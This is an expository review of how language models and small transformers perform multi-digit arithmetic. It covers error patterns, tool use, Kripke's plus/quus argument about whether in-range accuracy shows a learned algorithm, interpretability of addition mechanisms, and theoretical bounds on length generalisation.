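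When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected for a random wrong digit. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were off by one instead. The model's wrong answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 1.1%. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't a general property of language models.

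A model may not answer directly even when its reasoning mode is switched off. Mohsenvand tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model later trained to make the Sketchpad system, with reasoning off and a limit of 4,096 tokens. It used up the limit on 174 of 220 problems, although the longest answer had only about a thousand digits. With reasoning on and a limit of 32,768 tokens, it solved 3 problems instead of 23 and ran out of tokens on every problem it failed. The lower score is little evidence of whether reasoning improves the model's arithmetic, because it rarely reached an answer.

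Dalton avoided this problem by comparing only completed answers. The final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct finished 291 of 384 problems under both prompts within 2,048 tokens. On those problems, its accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the answer. The model often failed to finish 6-digit problems, so the excluded problems were probably harder than the rest.

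Dalton also had models from three training stages continue from reasoning written by the models from the other stages. All three answered more accurately when they continued from the final model's text, and given the same text, they were about equally accurate. The improvement evidently came more from writing better reasoning than from making better use of it.

### Frontier models and output limits in October 2026

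On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand tested current models on sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits, with 20 problems per length. The models reasoned in writing at a high or maximum setting and could produce up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The table shows how many of the 20 problems each model solved and, in brackets, how many times it ran out of tokens.

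| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 (1) | 9 (8) | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 (17) | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 (2) | 0 (15) | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 (6) | 4 (15) | 0 (20) | 2 (18) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 90% on 300-digit sums to 10% on 1,000-digit sums. However, it finished only three of the 1,000-digit sums and got two of them right, so the test shows little about its accuracy at that length. The token limit allows fewer than 33 tokens per column at 1,000 digits, which is very few for a model that writes out each column and then repeats the answer.

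Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3 both scored low on 20-digit products, but for different reasons. Gemma finished every problem and got 15 wrong, while GLM ran out of tokens on 18 and got the other two right. A higher token limit might help GLM a great deal but would not help Gemma. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also made real arithmetic errors. Both finished well within the limit, and their wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits.

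Twenty problems per length are too few to detect small differences in accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's better score on 1,000 digits than on 300 could easily be due to chance, and 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

Such results also go out of date quickly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to 8 digits, and every model tested failed at 15 digits. Six months later, four of the models in Mohsenvand's comparison solved all 40 products of 15-digit and 20-digit numbers. Newer models probably account for much of the difference, but the tests may also have differed in prompts and output limits.

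Researchers treat unfinished answers in different ways. Barman's group counted them as wrong, and Dalton left them out of the comparison of prompts. Raju and Netrapalli discarded the 1% of responses from which their software could not extract an answer. Mohsenvand counted unfinished answers as wrong but listed them separately, so readers can calculate the score with or without them.

### Calculators and code

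Many commercial systems use a calculator or code for large calculations, as Bolton and colleagues point out, so a test through an ordinary chat window may not measure the model's own arithmetic. In 2023, ChatGPT gave 71,786 × 21,638 as 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468. Yuan's group took the correct digits at both ends and the wrong ones in the middle as evidence that it had not used a calculator. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used a tool, so the experimenter needs to turn tools off or record every tool call.

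When a model can use an exact arithmetic tool, the remaining errors come from when it calls the tool and what it enters. Mohsenvand gave Qwen3.5-0.8B four examples of how to call such a tool, and the model called it in 81% of the cases that required it. After further training, the rate rose to 99%, but the model still set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems.

Length can still matter when a model uses a calculator, because the model has to copy the operands into it. Even rearranging numbers without doing arithmetic gets harder as the list gets longer. According to the formula Raju and Netrapalli fitted, Gemini 2.5 Flash reverses only half of lists correctly once they have just under 70 entries. A test of long sums with a calculator should therefore compare the numbers the model entered with those in the question.

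## Does accuracy inside the range show that the algorithm was learned?

When a model gets 99% of new sums right, it is tempting to conclude that it has learned to add and will therefore also add longer numbers. The argument behind this conclusion has three premises:

1. The model is nearly perfect on new problems of the trained sizes.
2. Only a model that carries out the general algorithm would be nearly perfect on them.
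3. A model that carries out the general algorithm is also right on problems of other sizes.

Therefore, the model will be right on problems outside the training range.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A test on new problems can establish premise 1. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, although a model could have the right procedure and still make mistakes in long answers or misread long inputs. Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because it is false if even one other procedure the model might have learned works just as well inside the range.

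### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke described a function of this kind. Suppose a student has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68+57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because what she has always called "plus" is really a function named quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

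Every sum the student has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. In *Machines of Meaning* (2024), the sceptic asks whether she meant plus or quus when she used the symbol "+" in the past. The sceptic claims that no fact about her settles the question.

Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the training data replacing the student's past sums. They conclude that accuracy on any finite set of examples can't establish that a model has learned the rule. They consider the reply that a model is disposed to answer in a certain way, including in new cases. The sceptic can then ask how anyone knows that the model is disposed to add rather than to "quadd".

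A trained network is an easier case than Kripke's student in one respect. A network with fixed weights that always picks the most probable token computes a particular function, while Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function the student meant. Anyone can run the network to find its answer to 68+57. But we can't tell which function it computes from its score inside the range.

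Quus looks contrived, but real networks have learned similar functions. Xu's four-digit models, which ignored every digit above the fourth, are one example. To compare such a limited procedure with the general one, write the odds between them after seeing a test score:

$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{limited}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{limited})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{limited})}$$

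If the two procedures give the same answers throughout the range, the last fraction is 1. The score then doesn't change the odds, however high it is and however many problems the test contains, so any reason to favour the general algorithm must come from something other than the score.

### Are simple rules likelier to be learned?

One such reason is that addition is simpler than quus, which requires everything addition does plus a threshold and an arbitrary answer above it. If training favours simple rules, it should produce addition more often than quus.

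Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, make this idea precise. They consider an ideal learner that looks at all the rules that fit the training data and picks the one with the shortest description. If the chosen rule $\hat f$ takes $|\hat f|$ bits to describe and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new examples is at most

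$$\frac{|\hat f|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 10,000-bit rule and 500,000 training problems, this gives an error rate of at most 1.4% with 95% confidence. A preference for short rules can therefore explain why a model succeeds on problems it was not trained on. But the guarantee covers only new problems drawn in the same way as the training problems.

The same preference can select a rule that fails outside the range. Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, written $0^n1^n$. The training set contains every string of up to four bits, and only 01 and 0011 have the required form. The rule "accept 01 and 0011 and reject everything else" is right on the whole training set but wrongly rejects 000111. It can still be shorter to describe than the general rule, which has to check the order of the digits and compare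 two counts. Yang and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

The list grows with the training range, from 10 entries for strings of up to 20 bits to 50 entries for up to 100 bits, while the general rule stays the same length. At some point the rule becomes shorter than the list, so a wide training range offers some protection against this kind of shortcut.

For sums of ten 10-digit numbers, a list of answers would be far too long to be a shortcut. A more plausible alternative to the general algorithm is a rule that adds exactly ten columns. Written out, this rule is no simpler than "add columns until the digits run out", but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and, with a learned absolute position encoding, a separate vector for each position. Such a network may well find it easier to learn to add ten columns than any number of columns. How simple a rule is therefore depends on the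 design of the network that represents it. Position coupling helps because it makes the general rule easier to represent.

Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, show how much an assumption about the rule's form can add to a few examples. They study functions on lists, such as reversing the order. Suppose that replacing or removing items before applying the function gives the same result as doing so afterwards. Then one example, [2, 3] becoming [3, 2], determines the result for [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 3 leaves [2, 4], which must become [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2 in the result. Removing the 2 leaves [4, 3], which must become [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4. The result must therefore be [3, 4, 2], and the same reasoning works for lists of any length.

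For addition, the corresponding assumption is that every column follows the same rule. If so, the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry determine every two-number sum. But scores on short sums can't justify this assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of the model's design. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question their assumptions too.

### Equal inside the range, different outside

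Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same six-layer transformer. The task was to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7. One model read the full written record of the calculation at every step. The other, a recursive model, worked on each subproblem in a fresh context and passed only the result back. Both learned from the same calculations, whose full records had at most 595 tokens.

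| Length of the full record, relative to the training maximum | Model that reads everything | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The answer is always a single digit, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The scores inside the range don't distinguish the model that fell to this level from the one that stayed above 98% at twice the training length.

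Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. For instance, an intermediate result may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, and a model that can see that result may learn to copy it. The table alone doesn't prove this, because longer records also put the first model's tokens in unfamiliar positions.

An older experiment avoids that problem. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained versions of Google's LaMDA language model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every string in training and testing had 30 bits, and only the number of 1s varied. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% on test strings in that range, but on average no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more ones.

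A procedure that reads the string from left to right and switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1 would have worked for any count. Anil and colleagues infer that the models instead counted all the 1s in parallel and learned which answer went with each count. Training required only eleven such answers, one for each count from 10 to 20, and a model can't use them to look up the answer for 21 ones. The wrong answers fit this explanation. The models tended to give one answer to strings with very few 1s and the other to strings with very many, so accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% from one count to the next.

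Writing out the steps did not solve the problem at the time. Anil and colleagues also trained models on strings of limited length to record the running parity after each bit. On longer strings, the models often got even the early steps wrong, although training had covered steps that early. Model size, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, made little difference. These results are about 2022 models and methods. Cho's later models with position coupling handled parity far beyond their training lengths, but the 2022 models had also been accurate inside the training range.

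### Fine-tuning language models on short sums

Barman and colleagues tested the argument on addition itself. They fine-tuned (further trained) six pretrained language models on 50,000 sums with operands of up to $n$ digits, then tested each model inside that range and in the near and far bands beyond it. They averaged the scores over three random initialisations.

In the plain version, the models read and wrote numbers as ordinary text. The other versions gave them extra help:

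- **Column decoder:** the model receives each number as a single vector, and a separate component with access to the aligned columns writes the answer from the units up.
- **Number features:** the text stays, but each number's tokens also carry information about its value. Extra training objectives encourage the model to keep track of such things as digit positions and carries.
- **Abacus:** the model receives position numbers that mark the columns, in the style of McLeish's group.

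| Model | Version | $n$ | Inside the range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | plain | 6 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | column decoder | 6 | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | plain | 6 | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-125M | column decoder | 6 | 100.0% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | plain | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | column decoder | 6 | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
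| Llama-3.2-1B | plain | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | number features | 15 | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | plain | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | number features | 20 | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Abacus | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | plain | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | number features | 30 | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Three of the plain models never became accurate inside their own range, so their failures outside it are not evidence for or against the argument. The other ten rows all have at least 91% accuracy inside the range. Their accuracy is between 0.1% and 73.4% at one or two digits beyond the range, and at most 34.2% at three or four digits beyond it.

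Among those ten, the Abacus version of Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest score inside the range and the highest on the longest sums. OPT-125M with the column decoder was perfect inside the range but got 1.5% of the longest sums right. Anyone choosing between these two models by their scores inside the range would have picked the one that did worse on the longest sums.

The column decoder performed almost the same with three different language models, scoring 58% to 59% on slightly longer sums and about 1.5% on the longest. This suggests that the decoder, rather than the language model, largely determined how well these versions handled longer sums.

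The argument's conclusion is false for these models, so at least one premise must be false too, but the scores don't show which. The models may have learned a limited procedure, or they may have learned to add but had trouble reading or writing longer numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test makes both the adding and the reading and writing more demanding at once. Some models also continue to work well beyond their training range. McLeish and colleagues used the same kind of position numbers but trained on far more sums, and their models generalized from 20 digits to 120.

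### What the internal states contain

Barman and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal state. They probed the state at the point where the answer begins, using 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The table shows how often a probe recovered the last digit of each operand and of the sum, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

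| Version | Last digit of first operand | Last digit of second operand | Last digit of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.0% | 98.1% | 12.7% |
| Number features | 99.6% | 99.8% | 84.8% |

In the plain version, the probe found both operands' last digits but almost no trace of the sum's. The extra training made the sum's last digit much easier to read. Accuracy also rose from 0.1% to 26.7% on sums one or two digits longer than those in training, but it stayed near zero on sums three or four digits longer. Encoding the sum's last digit was evidently not enough for the model to add longer numbers.

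The plain model solved 94% of sums in its range, so even though the probe's figure was only 12.7%, the model presumably worked out the last digit in a place or form that the probe missed. All the probed numbers were well within the training range, so the probes can't show how the model represented the longer numbers it failed on.

Even when a probe can read a quantity, the model may not use it. Dalton trained probes that recovered carries from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, then tried to change a carry to see whether the answer changed accordingly. If the model relied on the carry in that form, changing it from 0 to 1 should change only the digit in that column. A method that learned which part of the internal state to swap between two problems produced the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs in the final model and 1 of 64 in a version from an earlier training stage. Copying whole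 internal states from one problem to another never produced the predicted answer.

These negative results mean that successful probing is not evidence of the school algorithm, but they don't prove that the model lacks a carry mechanism, since the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place. In the earlier work that Dalton reviews, no one had found a mechanism in a language model that they could alter to change both a digit and the resulting carry correctly.

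### Collections of heuristics

Some researchers have identified procedures that language models use instead of the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, answer short problems such as 226−68. They located the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic, then examined individual neurons, the units that make up its layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the correct answers.

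Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron only slightly raises the probability of some answers, but for 226−68 enough of them raise the probability of 158 to make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns.

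To test whether the heuristics cause the answers, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They also found that switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that didn't match it.

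A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a four-digit answer, so a collection of such neurons can be accurate on small numbers without being a general method. Premise 2 rules out this kind of procedure. However, the evidence covers only operands and results up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B reads as single tokens, so the model never receives the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with one token per digit might work differently.

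*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a more orderly mechanism, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them much as one adds hours on a clock. On a circle with ten positions, moving six steps from 0 and then eight more ends at 4, the last digit of 14. Circles of other sizes supply the rest of the information.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a mechanism in only 28 neurons of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model used it for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it computed 6+8=14 and then converted 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14.

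Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a finding like this can justify trust that a track record can't. A general circuit supports predictions about new cases as long as the model keeps using it and it controls the answer, whereas a benchmark score doesn't show what will persist in those cases. The evidence from Llama supports their argument for different kinds of question.

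The support is weaker for larger numbers. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle. The circles alone can therefore determine only the last two digits of a sum, and something else has to supply the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues saw a sign of this when the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 after the copying step. They tested ordinary addition only on operands from 1 to 100. By itself, this mechanism resembles quus because it matches addition for sums below 100 and gives wrong totals for larger ones.

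The two accounts may be closer than their names suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one account and part of a two-position circle in the other. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers another account, in which the model tracks the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it, with some noise. For predicting accuracy on longer numbers, the range over which a mechanism works matters more than whether it should be called an algorithm.

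Training can also produce a method closer to the one taught in school. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication transformer that builds an explicit internal representation of the incoming carry when the problems are suitably formatted. The paper argues that this result is compatible with the findings about heuristics, because those findings concern large models whose training data never required them to handle carries systematically.

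A model may even use several mechanisms at once. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. They also cite a study of GPT-2 that found several circuits with little overlap, each able to do the same task on its own. This also weakens premise 3, because a model could contain a general procedure that works at every size and still get longer problems wrong if a different mechanism determines the output on those problems.

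Small transformers also differ from the school method in how they learn. Zhao and colleagues, whose models learned the top digit of a sum first, tested whether learning the lower digits depended on learning that one. They replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. In a reversed answer that digit comes last, so a model that works upwards from the units would not need it for the others. Yet accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed near chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when the answers were correct but the thousands digit didn't count towards the training loss. A model trained this way could still end up using the column rule, but it evidently doesn't learn the digits in the order that the rule computes them.

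### What accuracy inside the range does establish

A high score on new problems directly estimates the model's error rate on problems drawn in the same way, whatever procedure the model uses. This may be all that matters to someone who only needs sums of the sizes tested.

The score also rules out pure recall and any method that often fails on ordinary problems of those sizes. Ruling these out makes the general algorithm more probable, but not relative to other methods that give the same answers throughout the range.

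Accuracy inside the range establishes accuracy outside it in one situation. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model's prediction depends only on a limited part of the record, and the model is right on every such part in its training set, then it is right in any longer calculation made up of the same parts. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad works this way, since longer numbers never give the model an input it hasn't already seen.

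This reasoning depends on knowing what the model can see at each step, which comes from the system's design rather than its score. It also stops applying when the subproblems are new. Yang's recursive model was 92.4% accurate on records three to five times the training maximum, but its accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

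## What success and failure outside the range show

A model that gets every longer sum wrong may still be able to add two digits and a carry, but fail to find the right columns because training never covered their positions. Xu and colleagues' four-digit models ignored every digit above the fourth, so their score of zero on longer sums is not evidence that they lacked the carry rule.

### Four stages of failure in a small model

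In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) separated the causes of one such failure with tests that add one difficulty at a time. Shintani trained very small transformers on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. The 10,000 possible sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a failure on three-digit sums can't come from a missing case of the column rule.

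| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Same numbers in a longer format | 049+007=0056 |
| Three-digit numbers, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 |
| Three-digit numbers, carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 |
| Three-digit numbers, carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 |

The first obstacle was the layout. A model with an absolute position encoding solved 92.0% of the sums in the format it had trained on, but 0.08% of the same sums in the longer format. The longer format has twelve characters instead of nine, so the end of the answer falls in positions that never occurred in training. When Shintani added the longer format to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 44.3%. A simplified form of position coupling by itself made more individual tokens correct but no whole answers. This is weak evidence against position coupling in general, because the model had one layer and the method did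 not fully reproduce Cho's or McLeish's.

The next obstacle was the hundreds digit, which in a sum of two-digit numbers always equals the carry from the tens. Models trained on both formats still treated it as only that carry. For 241+320, such a model favours 0 because the tens produce no carry, although the correct digit is 5. Shintani added training examples aimed at this mistake, and gave a control model the same amount of extra data without them. The targeted examples reversed the preference, and on sums without a carry into the hundreds, the model got the top two digits right 68.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the control.

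However, only 3.3% of the whole answers were right, because the model attached the wrong lower digits to the correct upper ones. Shintani calls this a failure of recombination and compared how equal amounts of different extra data affected a model whose carry problem had been repaired. Examples that taught only the upper digits hardly helped. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy on the same test to 54.1%, compared with 31.0% for the control.

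The last error was in the tens digit. In a larger, two-layer model, when a wrong answer began with the right two digits, only the tens digit was wrong in 95% to 97% of cases. The digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Further targeted examples raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2% and helped in nine of ten paired runs.

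The layout test is the most useful part for other experiments. If a model fails on short sums written in the format of long ones, its failure on long sums is weak evidence that it cannot add. The results of the later stages are harder to apply elsewhere. Teaching the hundreds digit requires examples with real hundreds digits, so scores after that training no longer measure length generalisation. A larger model or a different format might produce the errors in another order.

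Nobody can retrain a commercial language model in this way, but its wrong answers can still suggest why it fails. Bie and colleagues find the first wrong digit from the left in each answer. They count a carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is one too low and that column totals 10. They classify an answer as "runaway" if it is at least 50% longer than the correct one, which suggests that the model had trouble stopping rather than adding.

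### Success without reading the whole number

A model can also succeed on longer inputs with a procedure that ignores part of them. Xu and colleagues trained transformers on four-digit numbers to compute the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number. With a divisor of 100, where the remainder is just the sum's last two digits, the model scored 100% at every length from 5 to 9 digits, but with 101 it scored between 0% and 1.2%.

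Both models had learned to drop every digit above the fourth. For 91234+15678, the true sum is 106912 and the shortened one is 6912. Both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 100, but they leave 54 and 44 when divided by 101, so the shortened sum gives the wrong answer there. The theory also predicts that this procedure will be right a third of the time with 150 as the divisor, and the model scored 32% to 34%.

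A high score outside the range is therefore evidence for the general procedure only if the likely alternatives would have failed the same test. Ordinary addition is a better test than remainders after division by 100, because every digit affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. Xu and colleagues argue that a model with relative positions, trained on $n$ digits, should fail on longer sums only when they contain too long a run of columns that each add up to 9. They put the probability of such a sum below $1/10^{n-1}$. For training on 20 digits, that is less than one in $10^{19}$, which is far too rare to turn up in a random test.

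### Does the method supply the algorithm?

A sceptic can also credit part of a model's success to the format the experimenters chose. The running totals break the addition of a long list into two-number sums, and the position numbers mark which digits belong together. The format already supplies much of what a child has to learn about adding a list of numbers.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. Their method works only for tasks with a well-defined structure that a scratchpad and position numbers can encode. They also say they designed both largely by intuition, and they leave tasks with hidden or unknown structure to future work.

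Even with this format, the model still has to learn the carry rule. The format doesn't specify that 7+8 with an incoming carry makes 16, and the running totals don't record the carries. The model has to infer both from examples and keep applying them in sums far longer than those examples.

Writing out steps does not always help. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to name the most frequent symbol in a sequence. The version that first listed each symbol with its count, as a person might, did much worse on longer sequences than the version that answered directly.

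The objection and the reply are compatible. Cho's results show that a transformer can learn the remaining rule and apply it to larger problems, but not that it could have discovered the running totals or how to align the columns.

Some methods give the model much more information. Hou and colleagues recently trained transformers on the complete records of a Turing machine, including its internal states. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* objects that training on such records makes the task trivial, because the transformer only has to memorise an algorithm that someone else has written out.

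### Why no finite test is enough

Tests of a method stop at some length, however little the method supplies. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) constructed a machine that follows the same steps as a correct machine when adding binary numbers of up to three digits, but stops too early on longer ones. The machine resembles quus and is not much more complicated than the correct machine, with 14 internal states instead of 11.

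Testing up to a greater length would expose this machine but not all others like it. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take the descriptions of any two such machines and return a length $L$ such that the machines behave identically on all inputs if they do so on all inputs up to length $L$. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular machine is correct.

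### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made an early attempt to predict success at untested lengths by analyzing the task instead of the trained model. They used RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. One line of RASP corresponds to roughly one transformer layer, and programs have no loops. A restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that transformers seldom learn reliably, especially arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

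The conjecture applies to transformers that are already nearly perfect inside the training range. It predicts that they are likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can represent the solution for all lengths.
2. The solution can be written as a RASP-L program.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails elsewhere.

Counting from one number to another meets the first two conditions. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer was almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, it did not generalise at all, as we would expect from the third condition.

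Ordinary addition has no simple RASP-L program, because matching the digits takes arithmetic on positions and the carries move in the opposite direction to the writing. In 20 runs at each training length tested, up to 45 digits, accuracy on longer sums was about 0%. Index hints, which label the columns, remove the need for position arithmetic, and models with hints could add longer random sums in either digit order. A harder test used sums with carries through every column, such as 381+619. Models that wrote the answer in reverse still succeeded, with most runs perfect at 50 digits after training at lengths above 40 digits, but models that wrote it in the usual order failed. The usual order, which needs a longer program, also worked once every carry length appeared equally often in training.

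These results agree well with the conjecture, but Zhou, Bradley and colleagues say that it can't predict how far a model will generalise, and that nobody can work out in advance how varied the data must be. They don't claim that the trained model runs the RASP-L program. They also excluded arithmetic on positions from RASP-L partly because models had struggled with it, so the failures on addition are not a fully independent test of the conjecture.

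### Later theory

Huang and colleagues later turned the conjecture into a theorem using a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), if a task has a C-RASP program, a transformer provably generalises to longer inputs under a particular formal model of training. That model is far from how transformers are trained in practice. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as involving a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, which converge to the same algorithm.

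Experiments on simple string tasks fit the theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for tasks that C-RASP can express. On other tasks, accuracy fell as the strings got longer. Both patterns held across seeds.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be. There are only finitely many C-RASP programs up to a given size, and any two that compute different functions disagree on some input, so some finite input length must be enough to tell all those functions apart. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate such a length in general, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. This holds under ideal conditions, where the learner receives every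 input up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly.

For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which includes all real ones, there is a limit on the string length needed, and it can be calculated. The limit grows exponentially with program size, and in the worst case shorter strings are not enough. If the limit were $2^c$ for a program of size $c$, a program of size 60 could require strings of more than $10^{18}$ symbols.

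Real transformers often generalise after far shorter training inputs, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tries to explain why. It proves that the limit is much smaller, and polynomial, if strings with repeated parts are measured by their compressed length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that C-RASP is too broad a class for useful limits, and derives limits for fixed-precision transformers instead. All this work treats tasks as yes-or-no questions about strings, so it applies to sums only after they are translated into that form. It can identify tasks on which transformers should do well, but can't certify a particular trained model.

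### Learning from an expert's moves

Papazov and colleagues aim for certainty about particular models. Their networks learn to act as finite-state transducers, machines that have a fixed number of internal states and read one symbol at a time. The symbol and the current state determine what the machine writes, where it moves and which state comes next. The machine works on an unlimited grid that holds the problem and all the intermediate results, so a longer sum takes more steps but no more memory inside the machine.

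The trainable version replaces the internal state with a vector $h$ and has three trained matrices for each symbol. When it reads a symbol, it multiplies $h$ by each of that symbol's matrices. The first product is the next state, the second scores every symbol the network could write, and the third scores every possible move. The network then writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores.

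The training data comes from a hand-built expert machine that carries out the school method. For every step, the network receives the symbol the expert read, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network doesn't receive the expert's internal states, so it has to learn what to remember from one step to the next. Papazov and colleagues compare this to students who watch a teacher at a blackboard but can't see what the teacher is thinking.

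The table shows the results for nine training configurations per task. A success means no wrong action in any test at the longest length.

| Task | Training examples | Longest training operand | Longest test operand | Successful configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
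| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The extension ratio for addition is at least 1,667. The 2025 version of the method reached 3,850 binary and 2,450 decimal digits before the graphics processor ran out of memory. Two common types of recurrent network also reached the test limits on the binary tasks, so the success doesn't depend on this design.

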